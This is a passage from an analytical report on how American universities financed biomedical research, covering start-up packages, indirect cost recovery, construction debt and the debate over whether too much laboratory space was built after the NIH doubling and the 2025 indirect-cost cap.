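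A school also cannot rely on an average when it hires only a few people. *Sponsored-research funding by newly recruited assistant professors* (2004) used the records of assistant professors Yale's medical school recruited in four years of the 1990s to build a Monte Carlo simulation, a model that generates many random outcomes to show how likely each one is. The size, timing and length of grants varied so much between individuals that the model predicted the school's cost recovery accurately only when it separated the researchers by type of research.

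An example shows what a delay in grant funding costs a school. Suppose a school hires a scientist with a $400,000 start-up package, then spends $100,000 a year on salary and $160,000 a year on overhead. After two years the scientist wins an NIH grant with $250,000 a year in direct costs, including half of the salary. At an indirect cost rate of 55%, the grant also brings in $137,500 a year for overhead. Apart from the start-up package, the scientist costs the school $260,000 in a year without a grant and $72,500 in a year with one. The grant lasts four years before it comes up for renewal.

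| What happens over ten years | Cost to the school | Present value when hired, at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| First grant after two years, then renewed | $1.50 million | $1.35 million |
| First grant a year late, then renewed | $1.69 million | $1.52 million |
| First renewal fails, new grant two years later | $1.88 million | $1.63 million |
| Both | $2.06 million | $1.78 million |

A one-year delay costs the school $187,500, almost half the price of another start-up package. The failed renewal, which leaves a two-year gap, costs twice as much. These totals assume the school does not replace the grant's $200,000 a year for laboratory staff and supplies. If the school replaced half of that with bridge funding, which keeps a laboratory going between grants, the two-year gap would cost another $200,000. It could instead let the scientist go, but a replacement would need a new start-up package.

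### The Arizona study

*Timing of revenue streams from newly recruited faculty* (2007), a study at the University of Arizona's College of Medicine, gives a more favourable first impression. It added up the money that faculty recruited between 1998 and 2004 brought to the college's central administration from research, patient care, tuition, gifts, royalties and patents. In present value, an assistant professor with a laboratory brought in $118,600 over six years and $255,400 over ten. A full professor with a laboratory brought in $172,600 and $298,000 over the same periods.

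These figures are all positive because the study counted only money coming in, not what the college spent on recruits. If the college's start-up packages matched the average for biology at a public Research I university, an assistant professor would have brought in 83% of the package after ten years, and a full professor only 46%. The study concluded that even the most successful recruits had to stay well over ten years to repay the college's initial investment. The ten-year figures must be partly projections, since the earliest recruits arrived in 1998 and the study came out in 2007.

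The Rochester scientists' average of $4 million each in grants isn't directly comparable with Arizona's much smaller figures, because the Arizona study counted only the money that reached the college's central administration and left out what laboratories spent on research. Rochester's study counted all the grant money and subtracted the school's costs, but it left out patient income, tuition and gifts, so it may overstate the loss. Arizona's figures don't measure the loss because they don't subtract the costs.

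The Arizona study recommended keeping faculty for longer. Those who had been at the college for more than 15 years brought in far more than their share of its income. Keeping everyone that long might not bring in as much per person, because people who struggled to win grants were probably less likely to stay. Rochester kept almost all its recruits through 2006 and still had a large gap.

Neither study shows what a typical medical school lost. The Rochester study covered 25 scientists at one private school during an ambitious expansion, and a few very large grants could have changed the result. It also had no comparison group, so it does not show how much grant money the school's existing scientists would have won if the school had hired no one.

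AAMC's 2013 survey covered more schools. On average, the 38 medical schools with complete data added 53 cents of their own money to each dollar of outside research funding, or $111 million per school. Of the 53 cents, 15 went to unreimbursed overhead for outside projects and 12 to overhead for research the schools funded themselves. Another 21 cents went to salary costs, which included start-up packages and bridge funding. The total includes research that schools chose to fund, so a school would not necessarily save 53 cents by turning down a dollar in grants.

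Start-up packages made up about 9% of what these schools spent, but 83% of Rochester's gap. Rochester's study covered only new recruits, while most researchers at an established school already have their laboratories. A school that hires quickly therefore needs much more money at the start than its usual research budget would suggest.

### Why schools accepted the loss

Guzick did not think schools should stop hiring scientists. As a research programme gains prestige, it can attract stronger scientists who win grants sooner, which Guzick called "a phenomenon of the rich get richer". Rankings also encourage growth because, according to FASEB, the common rankings of medical schools and research universities tend to measure the scale of research rather than its quality or stability.

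A university's own spending can also attract outside money. Ehrenberg and colleagues estimated that when private research universities spent another $10,000 per professor on research, outside research funding rose by about $17,300 per professor. Each additional $10,000 in total research spending per professor brought in about $395 more in gifts per student. But most of the outside funding goes to new research, which has its own overhead, so it does not repay the university's spending.

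A research reputation may attract patients too. According to Gardner, almost 10% of patient income at Rochester's main hospital came from people who lived well outside the area, but the report does not show how many of them came because of the research.

Patents were a weaker reason to expand. By 2000, Rochester had earned more than $43 million in royalties from a childhood meningitis vaccine, and half of that went to the inventor. Gardner considered another success on that scale unlikely, and forecast that patents from the expansion would bring in about $1.4 million a year. Ehrenberg and colleagues estimated that the median university made about $344,000 from licensing in 2000 after expenses, and that 51 of 138 lost money.

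The local economy stood to gain more. Gardner forecast that Rochester's expansion would eventually support about 1,245 jobs in the area, paying a total of $41 million a year. The medical school would not receive this money, but the prospect of jobs gave the state a reason to help pay for laboratories. New York voted $50 million for a later research building at Rochester, and by January 2009 its economic development agency had approved the process for releasing the first $25 million, according to Seligman. The university still put the project on hold until it could borrow again and was sure of the state's money.

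## How laboratory buildings were financed and repaid

Grants usually run for four or five years, but a university that borrows to build a laboratory may take 30 years to repay the loan. During the doubling, NIH rarely paid for construction directly. Universities paid for new buildings and later recovered part of the cost through indirect-cost payments on their scientists' grants.

### Why universities carried the risk

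NIH once paid for many university laboratories. In the 1960s it spent between $129 million and $474 million a year, in 2000 dollars, on building and renovating laboratories at outside institutions (NIH 2001). In those years universities could recover indirect costs only up to 15% to 20% of a project's direct costs. A White House study concluded in 1965 that this limit was too low to cover these costs, and the government replaced it with rates negotiated from each institution's actual costs. Universities came to rely on indirect cost payments to maintain and replace their buildings, and their rates rose sharply in the 1970s and early 1980s.

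Meanwhile, direct grants for construction almost disappeared. Congress last funded NIH's main building programme in 1969, and by 1971 NIH was spending nothing on outside construction. The National Cancer Institute awarded more than $100 million for buildings between 1972 and 1975, but from 1978 construction generally took less than 0.5% of NIH's budget. In 1988 Congress created a new programme, at first to provide safe laboratories for AIDS research. It received between $7 million and about $30 million a year for most of the 1990s, and $75 million in 2001. Most universities could get no more than $2 million per project and had to match the grant dollar for dollar. The maximum grant would have covered less than 6% of the cost of the $36 million research building Rochester was planning in 2000.

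Universities paid for the rest with gifts, state money, savings and debt. In 1996 and 1997, debt covered nearly a third of the cost of new science and engineering research buildings, including biomedical ones, at the 908 American institutions that did biomedical research, according to a National Science Foundation survey that NIH's working group used. Research hospitals borrowed 91% of their construction costs and non-profit research institutes 49%, so universities must have borrowed less than a third on average. Private universities depended on debt more than public ones, because some states helped pay for public universities' buildings.

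In a 2013 working paper excerpted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2013), the economist Paula Stephan writes that some universities did not have the money for new buildings, so they borrowed it from investors by issuing bonds. They assumed that better laboratories would house more active researchers, who would win enough additional grants to repay the debt.

### How the government repaid a building

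The government pays a university, a little at a time, for using a building for federal research. It does not pay off the university's bond.

Suppose a university issues a $100 million bond to build a laboratory and repays it in equal yearly amounts over 30 years at 5% interest. The yearly payment on a loan *P* at interest rate *r* over *n* years is *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ), which here comes to $6.5 million. The university pays $195 million in total, of which $95 million is interest. It owes the same yearly payment, called debt service, however many grants its scientists win. The average medical school's debt service on buildings rose from $3.5 million in 2003 to $6.9 million in 2008, according to AAMC figures that Stephan cites (the passage is also reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *We're Not Alone in Pointing to the Risks of Open-Ended Capital Projects*).

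When the building opens, the university adds depreciation and the interest on its debt to the pool of shared expenses that determines its indirect cost rate. NIH (2025) lists both in its definition of "facilities" costs. Depreciation spreads the cost of construction over the building's expected life, and the university adds it in place of the loan principal it repays. If the university expects the building to last 30 years, depreciation is $3.3 million a year. Interest is $5 million in the first year and falls as the university pays off the loan. Over 30 years, depreciation and interest add up to $195 million, the same as the debt service, so they also average $6.5 million a year.

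The government pays only for the space that scientists use for sponsored research, which is research funded by an outside organization. If that research takes up 80% of the building, $5.2 million of the $6.5 million counts towards the rate. The university pays the other $1.3 million for space that it uses for teaching or its own research, or leaves empty.

The university then divides the $5.2 million by the eligible direct costs of all its grants, including those in other buildings. If those costs total $200 million a year, the new building adds 2.6 percentage points to the indirect cost rate. This is a large increase for one building, since NIH estimated in 2001 that depreciation and interest on all biomedical research buildings came to about 8% of direct costs.

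Government negotiators have to agree to the new rate. Federal rules cap the administrative part of a university's rate at 26% but don't cap the facilities part, so a university at the administrative cap could still raise its rate by building another laboratory. In 2001, eleven institutions answered an informal survey by the working group. Three expected no change in their rates, and the other eight were seeking increases of up to ten percentage points.

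Even with a higher rate, the university receives nothing until its scientists spend their grants. For each $100,000 they spend in eligible direct costs, the university collects $2,600 for the new building. To recover the planned $5.2 million a year, it needs all $200 million of the research planned for each year.

### If the grants fall short

The table shows what happens if the university's grants are 30% below plan. It assumes that every funder pays the full negotiated rate and that the share of the building's space used for sponsored research falls by the same 30%, from 80% to 56%. It leaves out the cost of running the building.

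| Each year | Planned grants | 30% less |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible direct costs, whole university | $200 million | $140 million |
| Debt service | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Recovered through indirect costs | $5.2 million | $3.6 million |
| **Left for the university to pay** | **$1.3 million** | **$2.9 million** |

The university's own share more than doubles because the debt service stays the same while the recovery falls. Over ten years, it would have to pay almost $16 million more than it had planned.

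Negotiating a new rate would not help, because the university would claim 30% less space and divide the cost by 30% less research, which again gives 2.6 percentage points. If the scientists instead kept using 80% of the building, but with less money for each project, the university could ask for 3.7 points and again recover the full $5.2 million. The funders would then bear the loss, since they would pay more toward the building for each research dollar. The working group doubted that universities could always get a higher rate. It noted practical limits on how high rates could go, and warned that funders other than NIH might refuse to pay more for new biomedical buildings.

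A pooled rate can also hide a failed expansion for a few years. Suppose a university expects scientists in the new building to bring in $40 million of the $200 million, but they bring in only $28 million, while grants in the other buildings come in as expected. At the existing rate, the university still recovers $4.9 million a year. Once it negotiates a new rate based on the space actually in use, this falls to $3.6 million, as in the table. A university with few other grants would see the loss immediately.

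Some of the table's assumptions are optimistic. If the university received only 80% of the indirect costs due to it, the middle of RAND's estimate, it would have to pay $2.3 million a year with all its planned grant funding and $3.6 million with 30% less. The example also assumes that the laboratory stays useful for 30 years, but the working group reported that laboratories once expected to last two or three decades could become obsolete in less than half that time. A university might then have to borrow for a renovation while still repaying the original bond.

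A building also has to be heated, cleaned, repaired and staffed. Irizarry (2025), in *Universities Do Spend Indirect Costs on Research, And It's Still Not Enough*, gives rough estimates for a department of 20 researchers with $10 million a year in direct costs. Overhead would total about $8 million a year, including about $3 million for 20,000 square feet of space. At an indirect cost rate of 50%, the university would receive $5 million. These figures are one biostatistician's estimates, not a university's accounts, but they are consistent with the Rochester study's finding that indirect payments may not cover overhead even when scientists win their grants.

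Universities had a reason to borrow even if they could pay in cash. If a university spent $100 million of its savings on the building, it could recover up to $80 million in depreciation over 30 years, but nothing for the investment income it gave up. If it borrowed the money, the government would also pay 80% of the interest, or about $76 million.

### The 2001 working group

In June 2000 NIH's acting director, Ruth Kirschstein, asked a group chaired by William Brody, the president of Johns Hopkins University, to examine whether there was enough money for laboratory construction. The group reported in July 2001, midway through the doubling.

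The group believed the country had too few good laboratories. The 908 institutions had put off $5.6 billion in construction and renovation because they lacked the money, according to the National Science Foundation survey. They considered less than half of their biomedical space suitable for the most competitive research. The amount that needed renovation or replacement had nearly doubled, from 4.2 million square feet in 1988 to 8.3 million in 1998. The institutions reported these needs themselves and had little reason to understate them. Still, many of their laboratories dated from the 1960s, when NIH last paid for construction on a large scale.

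NIH was already paying more for buildings through indirect costs. It estimated that its payments for depreciation and financing rose from $243 million in fiscal 1990 to $521 million in fiscal 2000, about 3% of its budget. The group attributed the increase to NIH's growing budget and to universities' own spending on buildings.

One of its proposals was a federal loan guarantee, under which the government would repay the lender if a university could not. A similar programme for hospitals reduced interest rates by one to three percentage points, which would lower the yearly payment on the $100 million bond from $6.5 million to between $4.5 million and $5.8 million. The government would have to set aside only about 5% of the amount it guaranteed, or $280 million for loans covering the whole $5.6 billion backlog. The group also wanted Congress to give NIH much more money for direct building grants.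 At the 2001 level of $75 million a year, the grants would have taken about 75 years to cover the backlog, or half that with the universities' matching money.

A guarantee would have lowered universities' borrowing costs but left them with the main risk, which was winning fewer grants than planned. A university that borrowed at 4% with a guarantee, instead of 5% without one, and then won 30% fewer grants than planned would still have had to pay $2.5 million a year itself, compared with $2.9 million. As long as the grants came in, most of the savings would have gone to the government, because it was reimbursing most of the interest.

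The group knew that universities were taking a financial risk. Many of the projects in its informal survey had started "in anticipation of large funding increases for biomedical research". The institutions expected to need between one and nine more buildings each over the next 10 to 15 years, at total costs of $50 million to $1.2 billion. The group warned that indirect cost reimbursement created a "build it and they will come" situation, which was especially risky for institutions that did not yet have many grants. It also warned that universities could lose reimbursement if federal cutbacks left research space empty, or if Congress or the White House budget office changed the formula after the universities had built.

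Federal rules required universities to spend their depreciation payments on research facilities within five years. The group also warned that this could force unnecessary spending, particularly when a construction boom was followed by a period with little new building. Payments for laboratories built during the doubling could therefore push universities to spend more on facilities just as the growth in grants was ending.

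Despite these warnings, the group did not recommend less building. It considered the shortage of laboratories real, and its proposals would have made construction cheaper. But its report shows that university leaders and NIH understood the risk by 2001.

### Whether the government should repay construction debt

In September 2010, Bruce Alberts, then editor of *Science*, argued in an editorial that universities and medical schools had built too many biomedical laboratories. He blamed the government's practice of reimbursing them for construction debt and urged the government to reconsider it. Alberts and colleagues repeated the argument in 2014. They thought the reimbursement, like indirect payments on salaries, let institutions expand without investing enough of their own money, and they wanted the government to end full reimbursement on a ten-year timetable.

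A university receives no indirect payment for a salary it pays itself, but if it spends $1 million on debt service for the building in the example, it gets $800,000 back, provided the planned grants arrive. In *The writing on the wall*, Henry Bourne concluded that under these rules institutions "would be crazy not to invest scarce funds in buildings rather than people". The two kinds of spending also reinforced each other, because a university needed scientists with grants to recover the cost of a building and could charge much of their pay to those grants.

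Other critics thought negotiating rates encouraged waste more generally. In Nature's *Keeping the Lights On* (2014), the economist Richard Vedder of Ohio University called the system "perverse" for this reason. In the same article Maria Zuber, then vice-president for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the university lost money on every piece of research it did, even with a rate of 56%. Both could be right, because a university can lose money on a building and still build a larger one than it would if it had to pay the whole cost.

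In 2015, Arthur Bienenstock and Ann Arvin of Stanford and David Korn of Harvard replied to Alberts in *Issues in Science and Technology* with "Have Universities Overbuilt Biomedical Research Facilities?" They disputed that universities had too much laboratory space and argued that few institutions could afford to build without reimbursement. NIH had paid for almost no outside construction since 1970, so ending the reimbursement would leave universities without substantial federal money for any laboratories, even those needed for safety or new technologies.

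They also thought the arrangement was a good deal for the government, writing that the institutions "take on all the financial risk in creating the facility". Universities paid for construction, hired the scientists and gave them start-up packages, and recovered money only if the scientists won grants. The government had no commitment to any particular laboratory, so it could choose the best proposals each year.

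The two sides describe different outcomes of the same gamble. If the planned grants arrive, the government pays 80% of the cost of the example building, so the university has invested relatively little, as Alberts complained. If they don't, the university owes the full debt service, as Bienenstock, Arvin and Korn stressed. A university that expected steady growth would have given more weight to the first outcome.

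Ending reimbursement entirely would raise the university's share of the planned debt service from $1.3 million to $6.5 million a year, which supports the claim that many universities could not have built without it. But NIH and other funders could spend the $5.2 million saved each year on research, enough for about 13 typical NIH grants at their 2009 size. Alternatively, the government could keep reimbursing depreciation but not interest. The university would then recover about $2.7 million a year and pay $3.8 million itself. This would give it a reason to save or raise gifts before building, although that would be hardest for institutions with small endowments.

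Neither side estimated how much less universities would have built under different rules, so we know that the reimbursement encouraged construction, but not how much of the building during the doubling it caused.

### The 15% limit announced in 2025

On 7 February 2025, NIH announced a 15% limit on indirect cost rates. The limit applied to new grants and to existing ones for expenses from 10 February onwards, according to the text of the notice that COGR (2025) sent to its member universities. NIH had made about $35 billion in grants in the previous fiscal year, including $9 billion for indirect costs, and expected the limit to save $4 billion, according to The Conference Board's *NIH Research Grant Indirect Costs*. NIH pointed out that several large foundations paid 15% or less for indirect costs.

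If the university in the example, with $200 million a year in eligible direct costs, had an overall rate of 55% and received all its grants from NIH, its indirect payments would fall from $110 million to $30 million. If it spread the loss evenly across its shared costs, it would recover $1.4 million a year for the building instead of $5.2 million, and would have to pay $5.1 million of the debt service itself. That shortfall would be larger than if it lost 30% of its grants, and it would occur even if its scientists won every grant they had planned. A university that issued a 30-year bond in 2003 would still have had eight years of payments left.

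Universities had also worked under a limit of about 15% on indirect costs before 1966, but NIH was then paying directly for laboratories as well. It did not offer to do so again in 2025.

A flat rate would remove the incentive that Alberts had criticised, since a new building would no longer raise a university's rate. NIH would also pay the same overhead rate at every institution. Perlis (2025), in *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH*, examined whether more expensive institutions produced more from 5,143 grants of the National Institute of Mental Health, part of NIH. The indirect rate averaged 47.9%, and each 10% increase in the rate was associated with about 0.3 more publications per project, as well as more citations. Perlis considered the benefit modest and suggested moving some work to cheaper institutions. The study does not show that buildings or services caused the difference,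 because universities with high rates may attract more productive scientists. NIH gave universities three days' notice of the flat rate, whereas Alberts and colleagues had proposed making their change over ten years.

States, universities and associations sued. A group of states filed its case on 10 February, and on 5 March a federal court in Massachusetts issued a preliminary order blocking the limit, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NIH Indirect Costs*. The court made the order permanent in April, and an appeals court upheld it on 5 January 2026. According to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), the appeals court held that the limit violated a clause that Congress had included in NIH's budget laws since 2018 and was inconsistent with the health department's own rules on indirect rates.

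The administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court within the 90 days allowed, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, an association of behavioural and brain scientists. The Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation had announced their own 15% limits, but courts blocked those too, and the administration dropped its appeals. Negotiated rates did not change in 2025.

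The budget clause originated in a dispute over the first Trump administration's attempt to cap NIH's indirect rates in 2017. Congress has included language against such a cap in budget bills since then (Zhang, 2026). The 2026 version requires NIH to apply its indirect-cost rules as it did in the third quarter of fiscal 2017, and bars the health department from spending money on developing a different approach (APLU, *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language*, 2026). Congress has to renew the clause in each year's budget law, but a university may need the reimbursement for 30 years.

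President Trump's fiscal 2027 budget request again included a 15% cap on NIH overhead costs. The Republican senators who lead the relevant committees, Susan Collins and Shelley Moore Capito, said in April that they opposed a uniform cap, according to Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released bills that would keep the overhead rates negotiated as of fiscal 2024, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. Congress had not passed them by early December.

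The government has not adopted a replacement either. University associations have proposed the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, which would account for research overhead in more detail. They want Congress to introduce it across the government over two years and keep the current system until it is ready. In the documents accompanying the 2026 budget laws, Congress said the idea deserved further consideration and told agencies to discuss it with the appropriations committees.

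In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for all federal grants. It left the negotiation of indirect rates unchanged, citing Congress's instructions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. The proposal could still affect how universities pay for buildings. It would let an agency end a grant whenever the agency decided that doing so was in its interest, as the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains. If NIH cancels a grant, the university also loses the indirect payments it would have earned on the rest of the project. Congress has delayed the final rule until at least mid-December, but the National Science Foundation and the Education Department have proposed similar rules, according to Knott's *AAU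 and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

Universities can lose the income that repays their buildings even while their indirect cost rates and NIH's budget stay the same. NIH committed its whole budget in fiscal 2025 and 2026 but made fewer awards, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Knott's *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* reported that NIH awarded nearly 12% fewer grants in 2026 than in the year before Trump returned to office. One reason is that NIH now funds more projects in full at the start. Scientists spend that money over several years, and the university collects its indirect costs only as they spend it, so less may reach the university in the first years of the change, while its debt payments are still due every year.

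## How much was built and whether it was too much

In fiscal 1998 and 1999, American universities started building about $1.7 billion worth of new laboratories for biology and medicine. In fiscal 2002 and 2003, as the doubling ended, they started building $4.2 billion worth. Researchers and administrators still disagree about whether this was too much.

### Construction from 1990 to 2023

The National Science Foundation (NSF) surveys universities about their research buildings every two years. The table shows the combined cost of new construction projects in the biological and medical sciences that universities started in each two-year period. Figures up to 2005 come from NSF's *Costs for new construction of S&E research space in academic institutions* (2008), and later ones from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Costs for new construction of science and engineering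 research space*.

| Fiscal years in which projects started | Biological and medical construction ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 1.64 |
| 1994–95 | 1.26 |
| 1996–97 | 1.63 |
| 1998–99 | 1.66 |
| 2000–01 | no data |
| 2002–03 | 4.20 |
| 2004–05 | 4.10 |
| 2006–07 | 3.37 |
| 2008–09 | 4.59 |
| 2010–11 | 3.86 |
| 2012–13 | 3.00 |
| 2016–17 | 3.17 |
| 2020–21 | 1.63 |
| 2022–23 | 2.95 |

The biggest increase in the table comes right after the gap left by NSF's 2001 survey, which did not ask about construction costs, so the figures do not show whether the boom began in 2000 or in 2002. After the gap, NSF also raised its threshold for counting a project from $100,000 to $250,000 in a single field, which makes the increase look slightly smaller than it was.

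The starting level is also uncertain. The table's source puts construction in all fields in 1998–99 at $3.22 billion, but Science and Engineering Indicators' *Source of funds for new construction of S&E research space* (2008) puts it at $2.77 billion. Universities also later corrected their 2002–03 figures, which Inside Higher Ed had first reported as $4.4 billion for the biomedical fields. These problems are too small to explain the rise in construction to two and a half times its earlier level.

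These amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The Biomedical Research and Development Price Index rose by about 14% between 1998–99 and 2002–03, so construction still more than doubled in real terms. But building costs may rise faster than that index. Universities started 6.5 million square feet of biomedical space in 2004–05 and 5.4 million in 2008–09, when spending reached a record. The later projects cost 12% more in total because the cost per square foot had risen from about $630 to $850.

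The NIH doubling was probably not the only cause of the boom. Construction in all other fields, such as engineering and physics, also doubled between 1998–99 and 2002–03, from $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. In 2004–05, however, construction in the other fields fell by 37%, while biomedical construction fell by only 2%, even though NIH's budget had stopped growing quickly.

Universities took on most of the extra cost themselves. Across all fields, about two-thirds of the increase came from a category that Science and Engineering Indicators calls "institutional and other funds", which includes savings, gifts and debt. This category grew from $1.6 billion to $4.7 billion. State and local governments provided most of the rest.

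### When the building began

According to The Daily Pennsylvanian, the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, less prominent medical schools began their building boom during the doubling, but most schools started construction only after 2003. If so, most schools started building when they could already see that NIH's budget had levelled off.

NSF's figures for universities as a whole do not support this. Inside Higher Ed reported that 216 universities and colleges started research buildings in 2002–03, compared with 167 in 2004–05, according to *New construction of S&E research space in academic institutions*. Measured in dollars, universities had started slightly more than half of the biomedical construction of 1998–2007 by the end of 2003, if they built at least as much in the years missing from the data as in 1998–99. Most of the construction came after 2003 only if the boom is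 counted as lasting until 2009.

The claim fits medical schools better. In a 2002 AAMC survey, they reported investing $2.2 billion in new construction from 1990 to 1997 and $3.9 billion from 1998 to 2002, and they expected to invest $7.4 billion from 2002 to 2007. That is about $0.3 billion a year, then $0.8 billion, then at least $1.2 billion. The survey results come from a passage quoted in a blog post, Respectful Insolence's *The NIH a broken pipeline* (2008).

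The last figure was a plan, and universities regularly build less than they plan. They expected to start $4.51 billion of biomedical construction in 2006–07 but started a quarter less. This may not have been a response to NIH's level budget. Across all fields, universities started between 21% and 60% less space than planned in every two-year period from 2008–09 to 2022–23, according to figures in Gibbons (2024), *Science and Engineering Research Space at Academic Institutions*. The shortfall across all fields in 2006–07 was 36%, well within that range.

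A school that started building early could still open its building after NIH funding had stopped growing. The University of Pennsylvania was still constructing a $370 million biomedical research tower that it planned to finish in 2010, seven years after the doubling ended. Glen Gaulton, executive vice dean of the medical school, told The Daily Pennsylvanian that he expected NIH funding to return to growth of 3% to 5% a year. If that growth did not return, the university might delay finishing the laboratories and other facilities on two of the tower's floors. NIH's regular budget was instead about the same in 2013 as in 2007.

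Schools also had reason to continue with their plans after 2003 because many of their laboratories were full. In October of that year, AAMC (2003) told the White House science office that research space remained "a significant constraint for new research" at its member institutions. It asked for more federal support for construction, including the loan guarantees NIH's working group had proposed in 2001.

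### Growth in space and debt

Universities' biological and medical research space grew from 43.2 million square feet in 1988 to 61.2 million in 2001, or about 1.4 million a year, according to the National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Research Facilities* (2007). Between 2001 and 2005 it grew by 4.3 million a year, three times as fast. NSF measures laboratories in net assignable square feet, which leaves out shared areas such as corridors and stairwells.

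Stephan calls this an "unprecedented building binge" and writes that biomedical space grew by a third between 2001 and 2006. NSF's surveys, which fall in odd years, show increases of 28% by 2005 and 34% by 2007. Biomedical space at independent hospitals and research institutes grew by only 6% between 2001 and 2005.

Medical research space at universities grew fastest before the end of the doubling, rising by 7.1 million square feet, or about a quarter, between 2001 and 2003. Because a large laboratory takes years to build, universities must have started many of the new laboratories in 2000 and 2001, the years missing from the construction table. Some of the recorded growth may have come from converting other rooms or from better records. In 2023 the University of Florida's total reported research space fell by a million square feet, mainly because it had improved its accounting system, according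 to Gibbons.

*Sustaining the Engine of U.S. Biomedical Discovery* (Heinig, Krakower and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of an AAMC survey of medical schools about their growing debt. Stephan cites its debt-service figures, which show the average school's yearly payments rising by $3.4 million between 2003 and 2008. The 2008 figure must be a projection, because the article appeared on 6 September 2007, according to a notice from Wayne State University, but Stephan presents the increase as something that had already happened.

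The projection was probably fairly accurate for bonds that schools had already issued, since the payments on a fixed-rate bond are known in advance. At 5% interest over 30 years, an extra $3.4 million a year would repay about $52 million of new borrowing per school. That is an average, and schools that borrowed heavily could owe far more than those that paid with gifts or state money.

The Daily Pennsylvanian describes a 2006 AAMC survey of 84 schools, which is probably the same one. The schools planned to increase their research space by 26%, and they expected their NIH grants to grow by 30% between 2003 and 2008. If both had happened, their NIH funding per square foot would have risen slightly. But NIH's total budget grew by about 9% over those years. If these schools' grants grew at the same rate and they built everything they had planned, their NIH funding per square foot fell by 14%,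 before adjusting for inflation.

A single medical school could still reach 30% by winning grants from its competitors, but 84 of the country's 126 schools could hardly all do so. Howard Dickler of the AAMC, who co-wrote the article, called this "a disconnect." Shirley Tilghman, then president of Princeton, similarly said "It does not compute" of the idea that every academic medical centre could pay for its buildings by outcompeting the others.

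### The dispute over overbuilding

In 2014, Alberts and colleagues, including Tilghman, repeated the charge of overbuilding and blamed the problems of American biomedical research on an "erroneous assumption of never-ending rapid growth". Stephan also thought universities had expanded too much, because their grant income was lower than they had expected. The most successful institutions had kept their share of NIH money, so Stephan expected lower-ranked ones to suffer most and thought they would have to take money from other departments to pay for their buildings.

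In their 2015 reply in Issues in Science and Technology, Bienenstock, Arvin and Korn objected that no one had produced data showing that the country had more biomedical laboratories than it needed. They divided academic biomedical research space by the inflation-adjusted NIH research and training money that universities received. From 1987 to 1995 the ratio was just under 7,000 square feet per million dollars. It then fell to about 4,300 in 2003, because funding grew much faster than space, and rose to about 5,700 by 2011.

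They took 7,000 as a reasonable norm and concluded that universities still had too little space in 2011. Universities would have needed about 23% more space, or roughly 21 million square feet, to meet that norm. They saw no evidence of overbuilding and therefore no reason to stop reimbursing universities for construction debt.

The same figures look worse for a university with a loan to repay. Inverting the ratio gives the NIH money brought in per square foot, which was about $143 a year in the early period, $233 in 2003 and $175 in 2011. A typical laboratory in 2011 therefore brought in more per square foot than one in 1990, but 25% less than one in 2003. A university that based its borrowing on the 2003 figure could be short of money even if every bench was in use. Korn also co-authored AAMC's 2007 article, which described medical centres as facing shortfalls. Both accounts can be right,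 because a country can have too few laboratories while many of the universities that own them cannot afford them.

#### The choice of norm

The main argument for using the early ratio as a norm is that it had been stable for eight years. But it reflects the space universities had, which may not be the space they needed. Much of that space was old or poorly suited to competitive research, so a smaller amount of modern space might have served the same scientists. The ratio also leaves out research done in the same space but funded by companies, foundations and the universities themselves. If that research grew faster than NIH funding, universities needed more space than the ratio implies, and less if it grew more slowly.

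More funding also does not always require more space. A grant can pay a larger share of a professor's salary, or buy a more expensive microscope, without requiring a larger laboratory. Bienenstock and colleagues accepted that research might come to need less space per dollar, but they had difficulty imagining how.

#### The choice of price index

The article's text describes the funding as "inflation-corrected" but doesn't name an index. A general price index would make later funding look larger, and the space scarcer, than an index of research prices would.

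The article's ratio of space to funding probably adjusts funding for general inflation rather than research prices. NSF's figures show that biomedical space grew by about 28% between 2003 and 2011. The ratio grew by 33%, so the real funding used to calculate it must have fallen by only about 4%. Adjusted for research prices, NIH's regular budget had already fallen by 11% by 2009. Stimulus grants, or a larger share of NIH money going to universities, could explain part of the difference.

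The next table repeats the comparison using research prices. It divides biomedical space by NIH's whole regular budget, in the same 2024 dollars as the budget table at the start. The space figures from 2007 onwards come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and engineering research space in academic institutions*. The ratios are much lower than 7,000 because they divide by all of NIH's spending, in more recent dollars, so only the changes are comparable.

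| Fiscal year | Biomedical space (million square feet) | NIH budget ($ billion, 2024 dollars) | Square feet per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 56.2 | 29.9 | 1,880 |
| 2001 | 61.2 | 40.5 | 1,510 |
| 2003 | 70.9 | 50.2 | 1,410 |
| 2005 | 78.2 | 49.1 | 1,590 |
| 2007 | 81.8 | 46.1 | 1,770 |
| 2009 | 86.6 | 44.8 | 1,930 |
| 2013 | 95.2 | 39.3 | 2,420 |
| 2015 | 95.1 | 39.0 | 2,440 |
| 2023 | 101.2 | 49.4 | 2,050 |

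By this measure, universities had as much space for each NIH dollar in 2009 as before the doubling, and 30% more in 2015. If the ratio in the 2015 article changed at the same rate between 1998 and 2003, it had already fallen to about 5,700 by 1998, the same as in 2011. The shortage the article reports for 2011 therefore appears in comparison with the years up to 1995, but not in comparison with 1998.

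1998 is not necessarily the right norm, since NIH's working group believed that universities had too few good laboratories then. But the case for a national surplus is much stronger for 2013 to 2015 than for 2010, when Alberts first made the charge. Bienenstock and colleagues had data only up to 2011, and they acknowledged that buildings then under construction might "overshoot the mark". The 2013 budget cuts added to the imbalance, and universities could not have foreseen them when planning buildings during the doubling.

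#### What a national average hides

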